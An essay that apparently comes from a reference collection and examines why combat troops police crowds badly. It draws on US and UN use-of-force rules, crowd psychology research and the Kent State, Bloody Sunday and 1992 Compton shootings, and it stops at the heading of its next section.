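# The unfitness of combat troops for crowd control as a limit on domestic military force

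## What crowd control requires and what combat training teaches

Governments sometimes send soldiers to keep order among their own citizens, but armies recruit, equip and train most of their fighting units, called combat forces, to defeat an armed enemy. Crowd control means keeping order at protests, marches and riots, including dispersing people and arresting some of them. Combat forces have often done it badly. The cases people usually cite are the shootings at Kent State University in Ohio in 1970 and on Bloody Sunday in Northern Ireland in 1972. Many officers, judges and historians think this unfitness makes governments slower to use troops at home. If so, it is a limit on domestic military force that no legislature enacted. Armed machines have given the idea new importance, since whoever controls a machine may be able to switch it between combat and crowd control by changing its software.

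In his foreword to the US Army's official history, *The Role of Federal Military Forces in Domestic Disorders, 1945–1992* by Scheips (2005), Brigadier General John S. Brown counted domestic disturbances among the missions the Army would not have chosen for itself, and thought them perhaps the most complex and controversial of those missions. He also praised the Army's discipline in handling them. So the official view is that the job is hard for soldiers, but not that they cannot do it.

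### Two different jobs

A combat unit exists to defeat an opponent, but a police commander at a march has no one to defeat. The UN Human Rights Committee, in its *General comment No. 37 (2020) on the right of peaceful assembly*, holds that police should plan for the assembly to take place as intended, with as little injury to anyone and as little damage to property as possible. "Anyone" includes marchers, counter-demonstrators, reporters and passers-by. Someone who throws a stone loses the protection of the right of assembly but keeps his other rights, including the right to life.

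Combat and crowd control also start from different assumptions about strangers. The law of war protects civilians, so a soldier may not shoot someone merely because he does not know who that person is. But his work is to find the enemy among the people in front of him, and if he misses one, his friends may die. By contrast, the Committee says that police should presume a gathering is peaceful when in doubt, that pushing and blocking traffic do not amount to violence, and that one person's violence does not count against the rest. Amnesty International's *good practice for law enforcement for policing demonstrations* reminds police that assemblies are not the "enemy", which suggests that police need reminding too. Police trainers call the two attitudes the warrior mindset (the job is to fight dangerous opponents and survive) and the guardian mindset (the job is to protect the public and keep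 its trust).

In a combat unit the commander largely controls the decision to fire. Armies train hard for fire discipline, which means soldiers shoot only with an order or permission, and only at targets they have identified. Police standards give the individual officer more responsibility. Under the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), an officer who kills or seriously injures someone on a manifestly unlawful order cannot use that order as a defence if he knew it was unlawful and had a reasonable chance to refuse. The Committee adds that officers must answer for each use of force, and that firing indiscriminately or on full automatic at an assembly is never lawful, which rules out the volleys that infantry normally fire.

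Crowd control also requires different equipment from combat. An infantryman carries a rifle. The UN principles call for a wide range of means, including shields and helmets, which reduce an officer's need to use any weapon. They also include less-lethal weapons, which are meant to stop or disperse people without killing them, though they sometimes kill. These weapons require their own skills because their effects differ. Tear gas, unlike a baton, reaches whoever is downwind. The United Nations' *Guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement* therefore sets out lawful and unlawful uses for each weapon.

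The *Domestic Operational Law Handbook 2011*, written by American military lawyers, says that most service members are less well equipped than police for confrontations in which belligerent and innocent civilians mix. Units generally do not practise unarmed self-defence or shooting at less than ten yards. According to the handbook, probably only military police and special operations soldiers routinely learn the rules for using force inside the United States. This account describes troops in general as of 2011, and a unit that had just completed weeks of riot training would be better prepared.

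Success is also harder to see in crowd control than in combat. An infantry company can point to ground it has taken or enemies it has captured. Policing a march has succeeded if the march took place, few people got hurt, the police arrested those who attacked someone, and nobody went home with a new reason to fight the police next time.

### One scene under two sets of rules

Rules of engagement are orders that define when soldiers may use force against an enemy. US troops on duty at home follow a stricter set, called the rules for the use of force. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued both sets in a single instruction in June 2005. Much of it is secret, but military lawyers reprinted the open parts in the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020) and noted that the 2005 version was still current. The rules for home duty bind federal troops, but the National Guard, the part-time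 state forces that the president can call into federal service, follows separate rules while under state control.

The clearest difference is in what a commander may do without asking permission. Abroad, he may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a superior has restricted it or reserved the decision, but at home he needs the defense secretary's approval for any that the rules do not already allow.

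A line of soldiers across a street might face a few hundred angry people. Someone in the third row throws a bottle, and a minute later a man at the front puts his hand inside his coat.

Abroad, the soldier must first know whether he faces a "declared hostile force", a group that higher authority has named as an enemy. If he does, neither the bottle nor the coat matters. He may attack members of the group for belonging to it, unless they are surrendering or are too wounded or sick to fight. The definition covers civilian forces, though a lawful declaration against an ordinary protest is hard to imagine. The home rules, as the 2011 handbook lays them out, have no equivalent. Every authority to kill that the handbook lists depends on what a person has done, is doing or is about to do.

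If no declaration exists, the soldier abroad may still act in self-defence against a hostile act, which means an attack or other use of force against US forces, or force that directly impedes their mission. Read literally, that includes throwing the bottle. He may respond with enough force to settle the matter decisively, even if it exceeds what the thrower used. When time permits he should give a warning and a chance to stop, although the lawyers note that he has no duty to de-escalate. But he may use no more force than the situation requires, and only while the hostile conduct or the threat of it continues. Shooting a man over a plastic bottle that has already landed would surely break both limits.

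At home the basic self-defence clause is almost word for word the same, so a thrown bottle is still a hostile act, but the soldier may do less in response. Force is normally a last resort, and he must use no more than the immediate lawful purpose needs. He may use deadly force only when lesser means have failed or he cannot reasonably use them. With rare exceptions, he may not fire a warning shot. In practice he lifts his shield, someone warns the crowd, and the police go in after the thrower if they can reach him.

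Someone reaching into a coat is a harder case. Under the rules of engagement, hostile intent means a threat of imminent force, and "imminent" need not mean immediate. A soldier abroad, in a town where gunmen have been firing from crowds all month, might reasonably shoot before he sees a weapon. A soldier at home may also shoot if he reasonably believes he is about to die. The 2011 legal handbook notes that an attacker who moves first will generally beat a defender who reacts at the same speed.

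Most of the difference between a patrol and a protest comes from what the soldier expects a person's hand to bring out, not from the wording of the self-defence clause. On patrol it may be a pistol or a detonator, while at a protest it is far more likely to be a phone. Under both sets of rules, he must judge by the circumstances, and his training and experience strongly affect how he interprets them. Combat training encourages speed, and the 2005 instruction calls for commanders who know the rules well enough "to avoid any hesitation when determining whether and how to use force". The 2020 handbook also recommends exercises in which role players shout, spit and shove at a checkpoint before anyone produces a knife or a gun. But according to the 2011 handbook, soldiers often misapply the terms "hostile act" and "hostile intent" or treat them as interchangeable, and very few get any training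 in the rules for operations at home.

The military's rules for using force at home are also stricter than the US Constitution requires. Federal courts ask whether force was objectively reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene, and they have declined to require minimum force. The 2011 handbook advises planners who expect armed resistance to consider asking the defense secretary for looser rules, closer to what the courts accept. The limits are therefore partly a matter of policy, which a secretary can relax with an order, but soldiers' expectations of danger take longer to change.

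### Why indiscriminate force can unite a crowd

The psychologists Stephen Reicher, Clifford Stott and John Drury argue that mistaking a crowd for an enemy has a large effect on the crowd. Their theory, the elaborated social identity model, holds that people in a crowd act on a sense of who "we" are and what "we" consider proper, rather than losing their reason and acting as a single creature. That sense can change within an afternoon according to how another group, usually the police, treats them.

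*Variability in the collective behaviour of England fans at Euro2004* (Stott, Adang and colleagues, 2007) illustrates the sequence with the riot at a 1990 London demonstration against the poll tax, a flat local charge on each adult. Most demonstrators at first believed they were at a lawful, peaceful protest, and they kept apart from the minority who wanted a fight. After some people sat down on the route, police read the whole crowd as a threat and used force fairly indiscriminately. This gave the peaceful demonstrators an experience in common with the fighters. They came to see resistance as legitimate and the fighters as typical of the group, and they felt strong enough together to resist. Police took the increased hostility as proof that they had read the crowd correctly, and sent in more force.

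The model is consistent with some people wanting trouble from the start, as some did at the poll tax march. Its practical advice is to use force only against those who are violent. If officers pick out the person who threw something, the others can go on regarding him as an outsider and may even restrain the next one themselves, but if officers charge everybody, he gains allies. Otto Adang, a Dutch police researcher, made the same point to the Politieacademie, the Dutch police academy. He said that a riot squad that waits at a distance tends to intervene harshly, whereas officers already talking to people can remove the man who is throwing beer, and those around him understand why.

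Much of the field evidence comes from football. Stott and Adang observed 34 matches involving English fans in nine European Union countries and found disorder more common when police wore riot gear around fans who saw themselves as posing little threat. The fans' reputation seems to have driven some of that policing. Stott (2003), in *Police expectations and the control of English soccer fans at "Euro 2000"*, surveyed Belgian gendarmes and found that they held views of England fans consistent with fairly indiscriminate force, though the survey could not show what the gendarmes did in the street.

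The 2004 European championship in Portugal allows a rough comparison between the country's two main police forces. The Polícia de Segurança Pública (PSP), which covers the larger cities, including every city where England played, based its plans on the researchers' model. Its officers wore ordinary uniform, made early contact with fans and used force on particular people. The Guarda Nacional Republicana (GNR), which covers small towns and the countryside, preferred a more visible and reactive style. According to a press summary of the research, innovations-report's *World Cup 2006*, the GNR relied more on riot police to deal with minor incidents and, when it intervened, acted against England fans in general. There was almost no collective disorder in the match cities, but there were two riots in Albufeira, a resort in GNR territory.

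Stott and colleagues attended all of England's matches and the second night of rioting in Albufeira. They spoke to about 74 fans and collected 102 web questionnaires. They also examined three incidents in the cities that could have turned violent but did not, either because fans restrained one another or because police targeted the right people. *Tackling football hooliganism* by Stott, Adang and colleagues (2008) added structured observations and survey data, and attributed the calm "in large part" to the cities' non-paramilitary policing.

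That is decent evidence with some obvious weaknesses. Nobody assigned the two police styles at random, and nights out in a beach resort differ from match days in a city. British courts had been banning growing numbers of known troublemakers from matches, and the 2002 World Cup had been peaceful too. The bans alone cannot explain why England fans rioted in Albufeira but behaved in the other Portuguese towns, though the fans who chose Albufeira may have been a different sort. The researchers were also assessing their own advice. Times Higher Education reported that Stott had advised the Portuguese police on how to handle the tournament.

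A more important gap for the question of soldiers is that none of these studies covered combat troops. The GNR is a constabulary force, with military organisation but police training and duties, so the Portuguese contrast is between two kinds of policing. It supports the claim that treating a mixed crowd as a single opponent tends to turn it into one. Extending that claim to combat forces is an inference, but a reasonable one, because a platoon with rifles and no practice in making arrests has few ways to deal with one bottle-thrower without threatening everyone near him.

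### What the United Nations expects of soldiers at assemblies

The UN principles of 1990, adopted at a crime prevention congress in Havana, cover "law enforcement officials". A footnote extends that term to the military wherever military authorities exercise police powers, so the same standards apply to soldiers doing police work as to police.

Officials should disperse an unlawful but peaceful assembly without force or, if they cannot, with the minimum necessary. At a violent assembly, they may use firearms only when less dangerous means are impracticable, and only on the grounds that would justify shooting anywhere else: to counter an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest someone who presents such a danger or prevent their escape. They may shoot to kill only when that is strictly unavoidable to protect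 life. Political instability or a public emergency does not justify departing from these principles. The principles also ask governments to train officials in crowd behaviour, negotiation and mediation, which take up little of an infantry course.

In its 2020 comment on article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects peaceful assembly, the UN Human Rights Committee said that only officials trained in policing assemblies should police them, and that the military should not. Soldiers may support the police temporarily in exceptional circumstances, if they have had appropriate human rights training and follow the same rules. Neither police nor soldiers may use firearms simply to disperse people. Even during an armed conflict, the rules of law enforcement govern the use of force at a peaceful assembly, and civilians there are lawful targets only while they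 take a direct part in the fighting.

The Committee also holds that a state is fully responsible for any remotely controlled weapon it uses at an assembly, and should use one only with great caution. It rules out fully autonomous weapons, which could kill participants without meaningful human intervention once deployed.

These texts may not restrain a government in a crisis. The 1990 principles offer guidance to states, the comment is an expert body's reading of a treaty, and neither gives anyone the means to physically stop a troop deployment.

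### The legal barrier and the informal one

In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 bars federal military personnel from domestic law enforcement unless Congress has authorised it. The main authorisation is the Insurrection Act. Norwood (2020) explains in *National Guard deployments amid unrest have a long and controversial history* that this act lets the president use active-duty troops or a federalised National Guard to suppress disorder, insurrection or rebellion, either at a state's request or on his own initiative to enforce federal law. He must first issue a proclamation ordering people to stop. The law professor John Dehn told Norwood that the statutes leave the president very broad discretion over when troops are necessary. Governors can also call out their own Guard under state law. A president or governor who wants soldiers on the street can therefore often deploy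 them lawfully, and any remaining restraint has to come from outside these statutes.

Combat troops' unfitness for crowd control may act as an informal barrier, a practical obstacle to using them at home that no law imposes. It limits their use only if the person giving the order knows about it or fears its results, and holds back for that reason rather than because of legal advice or an approaching election.

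The barrier concerns a force's ability to police a crowd while keeping to minimum force. Its willingness to do so, meaning whether its members will carry out an order to act against the people in front of them, is a separate question. A parachute battalion might obey every order and still shoot the wrong people, while a gendarmerie with long practice at demonstrations might be able to clear a square but refuse to do it. The UN principles protect some of these refusals by barring governments from punishing officials who decline to use force that the principles forbid. Shields and riot training can improve ability, but they do not make a conscript willing to advance on his neighbours. Outside observers can easily confuse inability with unwillingness, because a government may leave troops in barracks whether it expects a massacre or a mutiny.

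## The case that soldiers trained for war police badly

The argument that combat soldiers make bad police starts from the observation that people under stress tend to do what they have practised most, which for these soldiers is mostly fighting. It does not assume that soldiers are cruel or stupid. An infantryman spends years learning to move towards danger, shoot quickly and support his friends with fire. A few days of riot drill teach him some new movements, but if he hears a shot at a protest, the habits that keep him alive in battle are likely to come back first, and he can end up killing someone who came to hear a speech.

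Much of the evidence comes from three shootings, at Kent State University in 1970, in Derry in 1972, and in Compton, California, in 1992. In each case the soldiers obeyed orders to deploy, so the failures concern their ability to do police work rather than their willingness to do it.

Training may not explain every failure, though. It probably caused the harm if soldiers did what they had been trained to do and would have been right to do it in battle. If they broke their training, the fault may lie with their officers, their equipment or a few of the men, and better soldiers might have done better. The three cases differ a good deal on this point. They also cannot show how often soldiers fail at crowd control, because people remember the shootings and forget the uneventful deployments.

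### Kent State, 4 May 1970

President Nixon announced on 30 April 1970 that American and South Vietnamese forces were moving into Cambodia, and student protests began within minutes. On 2 May someone at Kent State, in north-eastern Ohio, set fire to the building of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students to become military officers. About 750 Ohio guardsmen went to the campus, according to the presidential commission that investigated the shootings (its account opens the University of Northern Iowa's *Government Reports*). Many came straight from several days' duty at a truckers' strike in the same part of the state. The units that faced the students on 4 May were infantry and armoured cavalry, which trained mainly for war.

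Around noon that day students gathered on the Commons, an open space on campus, and defied an order to disperse. Some threw rocks. The guardsmen fired tear gas, but the breeze thinned it and students threw some of the canisters back. The troops then advanced with loaded M1 rifles, the standard American infantry weapon of the Second World War, and drove the crowd over a slope called Blanket Hill. They continued down to a practice football field, where a fence blocked their way, and stayed there for about ten minutes while students shouted and threw stones. Then they climbed back up the hill. Near the top some of them turned and fired for about 13 seconds.

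The commission, led by the former Pennsylvania governor William Scranton, counted at least 61 shots by guardsmen at Kent State, in a passage reprinted by the Twinsburg City School District. The shots killed four students and wounded nine, one of whom was paralysed for life. The commission called the violence of some students "intolerable" and the gunfire "inexcusable". It accepted that the guardsmen might have been in some danger, but said the danger did not call for lethal force. *Commission Asks Ban on Live Ammo* (1970), an Associated Press story in The Harvard Crimson, reports that the commission said Kent State must be the last time guardsmen routinely carried loaded rifles to face student demonstrators.

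That demand was sensible, because a guardsman whose tear gas had failed had little left but a rifle that could kill at several hundred yards. All four of the dead were more than 80 yards from the men who fired. Police with shields and batons could have hurt people that day, but only at close range.

Police, however, sometimes use their guns just as badly. Less than two weeks after Kent State, city and state police fired on students at Jackson State, a historically black college in Mississippi, and killed two people. The Scranton Commission investigated that shooting too and reached similar conclusions. The men who fired were full-time police, so a civilian background evidently doesn't guarantee that officers won't fire into a crowd.

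The guardsmen have generally said they fired in self-defence because they thought the students were about to overrun them. DocsTeach's *Map of Kent State University Shootings* records that a federal grand jury indicted eight of them. A judge acquitted them in 1974 before they had to present a defence. In 1979 Ohio settled with the wounded students and the families of the dead. The guardsmen and officials in the case signed a statement of regret, in which they said that some of the men, frightened by earlier events, may have believed their lives were in danger, and that in hindsight another method would have resolved the confrontation. This is close to an admission that the Guard had the wrong tools and tactics. It does not settle whether the men's fear was reasonable, though the distances suggest they had no good reason to fear most of the people they shot.

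Historians still disagree about how the firing at Kent State started. An essay from the university on the search for historical accuracy about the shootings warns that no single book is definitive and that errors persist even in college textbooks. Some writers believe someone gave an order to fire, while others think a few frightened men began and the rest followed. The answer matters for the argument about training. If there was an order, the men obeyed it as soldiers do, and the main failure was the commander's decision to respond to stones with a volley. If there was none, the men broke fire discipline, one of the first things combat training teaches.

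More military training might have helped at Kent State. The Guardsmen there were part-timers, and regular soldiers with longer service and tighter fire discipline might have walked back over the hill without shooting. In Detroit in 1967, regular paratroopers fired far less than the Guard did. Kent State is therefore weak evidence that training for war makes soldiers dangerous to crowds, and much better evidence that a government should not send tired part-timers to control a crowd with loaded battle rifles and little riot preparation.

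The shootings did not calm the campuses. Roughly four million students across the country went on strike and shut down 800 campuses, according to DocsTeach's *Campus Scene, Kent State University (OH)*. But in a Gallup poll cited on the same page, 58 percent of respondents blamed the students. A governor who looked only at the poll might have concluded that bad policing by soldiers did little political harm.

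### Derry, 30 January 1972

Derry, officially Londonderry, was far more dangerous for soldiers than an Ohio campus. The authorities had brought in the British Army in August 1969, after violent clashes between residents and the police, whom many of the city's Catholic nationalists saw as agents of a hostile Protestant government. By January 1972 two rival wings of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, dominated a large part of the city. Lord Widgery, England's most senior judge, led the first inquiry into the events of 30 January. His *Report of the Tribunal appointed to inquire into the events on Sunday* (Widgery, 1972) records 2,656 shots and 456 nail and gelignite bombs aimed at the security forces in the city between August 1971 and early February 1972. The security forces fired 840 live rounds in reply. Attackers killed two members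 of the security forces in the last two weeks of January.

Civil rights campaigners planned to march to the city's Guildhall that Sunday to protest against internment, the detention of suspected terrorists without trial. The government had banned marches, but the senior local police officer, Frank Lagan, advised letting this one go ahead. The Army decided to allow it in the nationalist districts, block the roads to the Guildhall, and arrest any rioters. Major General Robert Ford, who commanded land forces in Northern Ireland, sent for the 1st Battalion of the Parachute Regiment (1 PARA), based near Belfast, to make the arrests.

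A second inquiry, under the judge Lord Saville, took twelve years. *Principal Conclusions and Overall Assessment of the Bloody Sunday Inquiry* (Saville, Hoyt and Toohey, 2010) traced Ford's choice to his frustration with the young men who rioted in the city almost daily. After visiting Derry in early January, he told his superior that the Army was "virtually incapable" of dealing with them. He wrote that he was coming to believe the minimum force required was to shoot selected ringleaders after clear warnings. The inquiry found that nobody adopted this idea and that it had nothing to do with the plan for the march. Still, it is striking that a general could describe shooting rioters as minimum force. Ford instead added a battalion, hoping it would catch a large number of rioters at once.

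Lawyers who cross-examined the officers before Widgery suggested that Ford had picked 1 PARA because it was the roughest unit in the province. Saville and colleagues rejected the idea of a plan to kill anyone, but they criticised the choice because the battalion had a reputation for using excessive physical violence and was likely to worsen relations with nationalists. They still thought Ford had no reason to expect that its soldiers would shoot people without justification.

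The brigade's operation order assigned 1 PARA a "scoop-up", in which they were to arrest as many "hooligans and rioters as possible". The soldiers were to go in only on the order of the brigade commander, Brigadier Patrick MacLellan, who expected them to go on foot.

#### The order and the breach

When the marchers reached the city centre, most turned away from the Army's barriers towards a meeting in the Bogside, a nationalist district, but some stayed to throw stones. At one barrier, soldiers of another infantry battalion, the 2nd Battalion of the Royal Green Jackets, responded with rubber bullets and a water cannon. Saville and colleagues thought the soldiers acted with restraint and used no more force than they needed.

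Shortly before four o'clock, two paratroopers in a derelict building shot 15-year-old Damien Donaghey in the thigh. Fragments from their five shots also injured a 55-year-old man standing behind him. Donaghey had been throwing stones. The soldiers said he was about to throw a nail bomb, and the inquiry thought each probably believed or at least suspected this. They were in a small group on the edge of a district where people did throw nail bombs, and they saw an arm go back. An IRA man then fired one shot at other soldiers and hit a drainpipe.

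Lieutenant Colonel Derek Wilford, who commanded 1 PARA, asked to send one company through a barrier to arrest rioters. MacLellan waited about 12 minutes, until he thought a gap had opened between the rioters and the peaceful marchers, and then agreed. He told the battalion not to conduct a "running battle" down Rossville Street, which led into the Bogside, and this order was sound by the crowd psychologists' standards.

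Wilford sent the company that MacLellan had authorised, but he also sent another, Support Company, which drove through a different barrier into the Bogside in armoured vehicles. The rioting was dying down by then, and he believed this was the only way to make arrests. According to Saville and colleagues, he also wanted to show that the way to deal with rioters was to go after them aggressively, as his men did in Belfast. He compared the local troops who stood behind barricades while people stoned them to "Aunt Sallies", the dolls people throw things at in fairground games.

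The men of Support Company had not watched the rioting, so they could not tell a rioter from a marcher unless he was still throwing things when they arrived. The arrest operation was close to useless. The soldiers caught only six people in the area where they first got out of their vehicles. A police commander would probably have seen the problem at once, but a commander who thinks of the Bogside as enemy ground is less concerned with which people there were rioting.

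#### Ten minutes in the Bogside

A British officer, whom the inquiry called Lieutenant N, fired the first rifle shots in the Bogside. He fired three rounds over the heads of people in an alley, some of whom were throwing stones at his men and some of whom had been trying to free a man a soldier had arrested. He said he had no other way to stop them, but the inquiry thought he probably wanted to frighten them into moving. Other soldiers heard the shots and took them for an IRA attack or a response to one. Sounds echoed off the old city walls and the tall flats, and even the firing of a rubber bullet could sound like a bomb.

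Support Company fired more than 100 rounds in about ten minutes. The battalion's soldiers killed 13 people that day and injured a similar number. According to Saville and colleagues, none of them was threatening to kill or seriously injure anyone. One of the dead, 17-year-old Gerald Donaghey, probably had nail bombs in his pockets, but he was trying to get away, and the bullet that killed him had first passed through another man.

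Every soldier carried the Yellow Card, the Army's instructions for opening fire in Northern Ireland. It required minimum force, aimed shots only and, in most cases, a warning before firing. Many of the men had already cocked their rifles in breach of the card, and none of those who hit anyone gave a warning.

The Saville Inquiry concluded that most of the shooting probably came from a mistaken belief that the IRA was attacking in strength. Believing this, the soldiers lost their self-control, "forgetting or ignoring their instructions and training". The inquiry found a "serious and widespread loss of fire discipline".

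Parts of this account fit the case against war-trained troops well. Wilford knew his men had learned to meet an attack by going forward to find the enemy, and that they would not withdraw. An officer of the Green Jackets told the inquiry that a soldier who thinks he is under fire automatically fires back, and that such firing spreads quickly and is hard to stop. The company commander, Major Edward Loden, was surprised by how much shooting he heard, but he assumed his men had met gunmen and left the control of fire to his junior leaders, as he would in battle. He gave no order to restrain it until after his soldiers had shot the last of the casualties. The inquiry did not blame him for this. An officer trained for war had good reason to think heavy firing meant a heavy attack, whereas a police commander at a march might have thought first that something had gone badly wrong.

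Mistaken fear does not explain all of the shooting. Four soldiers of the company's Anti-Tank Platoon entered the courtyard of Glenfada Park North and shot at people who were mostly running away, killing two and wounding at least four. The inquiry was sure that these soldiers either believed nobody there was a threat or did not care whether anyone was, and it thought it unlikely that at least three of them fired in panic. It suggested that soldiers like these may have thought everyone in front of them belonged to the IRA or supported it, and so deserved to be shot. If so, they had in effect declared a whole neighbourhood a hostile force, though their superiors had not done so and the rules did not allow it.

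#### Training, unit culture or a broken order

The conduct of other soldiers in Derry that day is harder to reconcile with the idea that training for war was to blame. The Green Jackets were also infantry, but they stood and endured stone-throwing without firing a rifle at the crowd. C Company, the other company Wilford sent, also entered the Bogside on foot and did not fire a shot, although its men belonged to the same battalion and had much the same training. Elsewhere in the city, soldiers from other units fired at IRA gunmen who had fired at them, and the inquiry thought at least one of these soldiers, who wounded his attacker, was justified.

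That leaves two main explanations, that the unit was unusually aggressive and that its commander broke an order. The Irish Times' *British troops 'lost discipline' on Bloody Sunday* reported that Company Sergeant Major Lewis, who was responsible for discipline in Support Company, told Saville that a loss of discipline had contributed to the killings. The political blog Left Foot Forward blamed the regiment's aggressive ethos, and pointed out that some of the men who killed had three to five years' experience, so frightened recruits could not account for all the killings. In *Paras hit back at Bloody Sunday report* (2010), six former soldiers told the BBC that criticism of Wilford came from a political need to blame someone of rank. Wilford always maintained that his men came under fire first, but Saville's inquiry rejected this.

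The evidence for the culture explanation is thinner than its popularity suggests. Lawyers argued to the inquiry that soldiers in Northern Ireland had come to think they could shoot with impunity, because the Army's own police would investigate them sympathetically. Saville and his colleagues declined to rule on this, saying they would have had to examine every earlier shooting as closely as Bloody Sunday. So the case for an aggressive culture in 1 PARA rests on its reputation, on how some of its men treated the people they arrested, and on Wilford's contempt for soldiers who stood still. This makes the explanation plausible, but C Company's restraint counts against it almost as much as against the training explanation.

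The explanation that Wilford broke an order has firmer support. If he had obeyed MacLellan, Support Company would have stayed out of the Bogside, and Lieutenant N would not have fired into the alley. Wilford's disobedience explains why frightened and aggressive men with rifles met a crowd they could not sort into rioters and marchers, but not why men then shot people in the back.

Unlike Saville, Widgery had concluded in 1972 that the soldiers came under fire first and that there was no general breakdown in discipline, although he thought the shooting in Glenfada Park "bordered on the reckless". But he attributed more of the soldiers' conduct to their training than Saville did, writing that it had made them aggressive and quick to decide. He also described soldiers of 1 PARA returning fire with "no particular concern for the safety of others in the vicinity of the target". The Irish government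 later used that remark against him in an assessment reproduced in CAIN's *Bloody Sunday and the Report of the Widgery Tribunal*, and asked why anyone would choose such men to make arrests where the IRA might attack.

The two inquiries disagree about the role of training. On Widgery's account, the paratroopers acted largely as the Army had trained them to and people died, while on Saville's, people died because the paratroopers forgot or ignored their training. Saville's account deserves more weight because his inquiry had far more time and evidence, and the government has accepted its findings. A defender of the argument that training for war was to blame can reply that the men forgot the rules on the Yellow Card, which were fairly new and went against instinct, but remembered the older lesson to advance and shoot. That would explain why men who thought they were under attack fired, but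 not why others fired calmly at people they knew were harmless.

#### The trial of Soldier F

The only trial of a British soldier over the killings ended in October 2025 (ICTJ, *British Ex-Soldier Acquitted of Murder in 1972 Bloody Sunday Massacre*, 2025). Prosecutors charged a former lance corporal, known as Soldier F, with two murders and five attempted murders in Glenfada Park North. Judge Patrick Lynch, sitting in Belfast without a jury, acquitted him of all seven charges. The Judicial Communications Office's summary, *Court Finds Solder F Not Guilty* (2025), shows that the verdict had little to do with whether the shooting was lawful.

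Nobody could prove which soldier had fired which shot. The prosecution depended on old statements by Soldiers G and H, two of the men who had gone into the courtyard with F. They had given the earliest statements to military police under compulsion and without a lawyer. The judge believed that the military police had then compared soldiers' accounts and gone back to the soldiers about contradictions. G and H had both lied under oath to Widgery, and H had also lied to Saville. By their own accounts they had taken part in the shooting, so they had a reason to say that F had fired too. The defence could not cross-examine either man about the statements, which were more than fifty years old. The law barred prosecutors from using F's own statements to the inquiries against him.

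Lynch was nevertheless sure that members of the regiment had shot unarmed civilians from 50 metres or less, and that they neither needed to defend themselves nor thought they did. He said the soldiers had "totally lost all sense of military discipline" and contrasted them with the paratroopers who fought German armoured divisions in the Netherlands in 1944. He thought the shooting betrayed the standards of soldiers. He also cited evidence that Soldier H, in a later operation in Belfast, kept firing up a street after the shooting had ended and had to be physically stopped by other soldiers. If that evidence is right, some of what happened in Glenfada Park may be explained by one or two men whom no training had made safe and whom their officers allowed out of sight.

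Whatever their cause, the killings strengthened the Provisional IRA, the larger of the IRA's two wings, and made the conflict more violent in the following years, according to Saville and colleagues.

### Compton, May 1992

On 29 April 1992, a jury acquitted police officers who had beaten Rodney King, a black motorist, and riots broke out across Los Angeles. President George H. W. Bush used the Insurrection Act to send in soldiers and Marines. Daly (2020) describes in *1992*, an article for the Marine magazine *Leatherneck*, how about 1,500 Marines came from Camp Pendleton. Many had fought in the Gulf War the year before. On 1 May, with television crews watching, they collected riot gear at an air station and learned some formations. They drove into the city the next day.

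During the Los Angeles riots, a group of Marines went with two Compton police officers to a domestic dispute. Someone inside the house fired two shotgun rounds through the door and hit the officers with birdshot. One officer shouted "Cover me!", meaning that the Marines should aim at the house and be ready to fire if they had to. Marines use the same words to mean firing at once, so that the enemy keeps his head down while a comrade moves. Schnaubelt (1997), in *Lessons in Command and Control from the Los Angeles Riots*, quotes an account that the Marines fired more than 200 bullets into the house. Daly's retelling mentions no injuries to the people inside.

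Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of training for war doing harm. Nobody panicked or broke an order, and nobody has suggested that these Marines disliked the people of Compton. They heard a wounded man's request for cover and responded immediately and correctly, as they had been trained to understand it. If the house had been an enemy position, they might have saved his life. Troops giving covering fire shoot at a whole position and don't need to see whom they are shooting at. Police have very little use for it, since a gunman's children may be in the house with him.

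Chad Cole, one of the Marines who went to Los Angeles, told Daly that the short training had not worried him because Marines could adapt and learn quickly. He said it was all about "immediate response to orders". He was probably right about the formations, but in Compton the immediate response was the problem. Men who reacted less quickly might have asked the officer what he wanted.

There are good reasons not to generalise too much from this incident. Major General James Delk, who oversaw the California National Guard during the riots, wrote that "cover me" meant the same thing to Army and Guard soldiers as it did to the police officer. Those soldiers had also trained for war. The Marines were misled by one phrase in their service's vocabulary, which an officer could have corrected in five minutes. The most worrying part is that nobody thought to do so. Two organisations may share hundreds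 of ordinary words without knowing which of them mean different things, and a day of riot drill is unlikely to reveal the differences before a misunderstanding in the field does.

The call also involved one house and a person who had just shot two policemen, not a crowd. Police in that part of California often met gunfire, and Delk, in *The 1992 Los Angeles Riots*, counted 771 gang-related homicides in the county in 1991. Some use of deadly force might have been lawful at that door. The Marines' response was wrong because they fired too much and without a target. That is some evidence of how they would behave near armed people, but weaker evidence of how they would handle a march.

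The rest of the deployment was quieter. The worst of the rioting was over by the time the Marines arrived, and they mostly guarded shops and street corners while the police went elsewhere. A few people fired at them from cars or from cover. A reporter who travelled with one company wrote that the troops struggled with boredom. A grocery near Compton reopened because troops were guarding it, and one officer remembered customers thanking them.

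The police had a much bloodier week. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), law officers killed ten young men in five days of unrest, and police fired 88 rounds in gunfights around a single housing project. The officers in all ten cases said they were under attack, though friends and relatives disputed this in some of them. The comparison is unfair to the police, because they were on the streets when the violence was at its worst. Even so, the Marines' 200 bullets show that soldiers shoot too much only if police would have fired less in the same places at the same hours, and nobody can know that.

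Some of the soldiers who served in Los Angeles would reject this argument. In an account published by the California State Military Museum, the commander of a National Guard infantry battalion says that his men could account for every round they fired and that their training for combat in cities was essential. In his view, they were mostly working in small groups in streets where people had guns, rather than doing riot control. An infantryman's habits of moving carefully and watching windows are useful for that job, but they become dangerous when the person at the window is a bystander or when someone nearby asks for cover.

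Dwight Stirling, a law lecturer and California Guard officer, thought the Marines had been the wrong choice because of their training. Sid Heal, a lieutenant in the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, had watched the police struggle during the riots. He complained after hearing that Marines were preparing for missions abroad with the latest weapons but, as the Los Angeles Times' *Marines Take a Tip From L.A. Riots* (1995) described it, only the crudest methods for handling mobs. When Marines went to Somalia in 1995 to protect departing United Nations troops, they took non-lethal devices with them.

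## The case that discipline and preparation matter more than combat training

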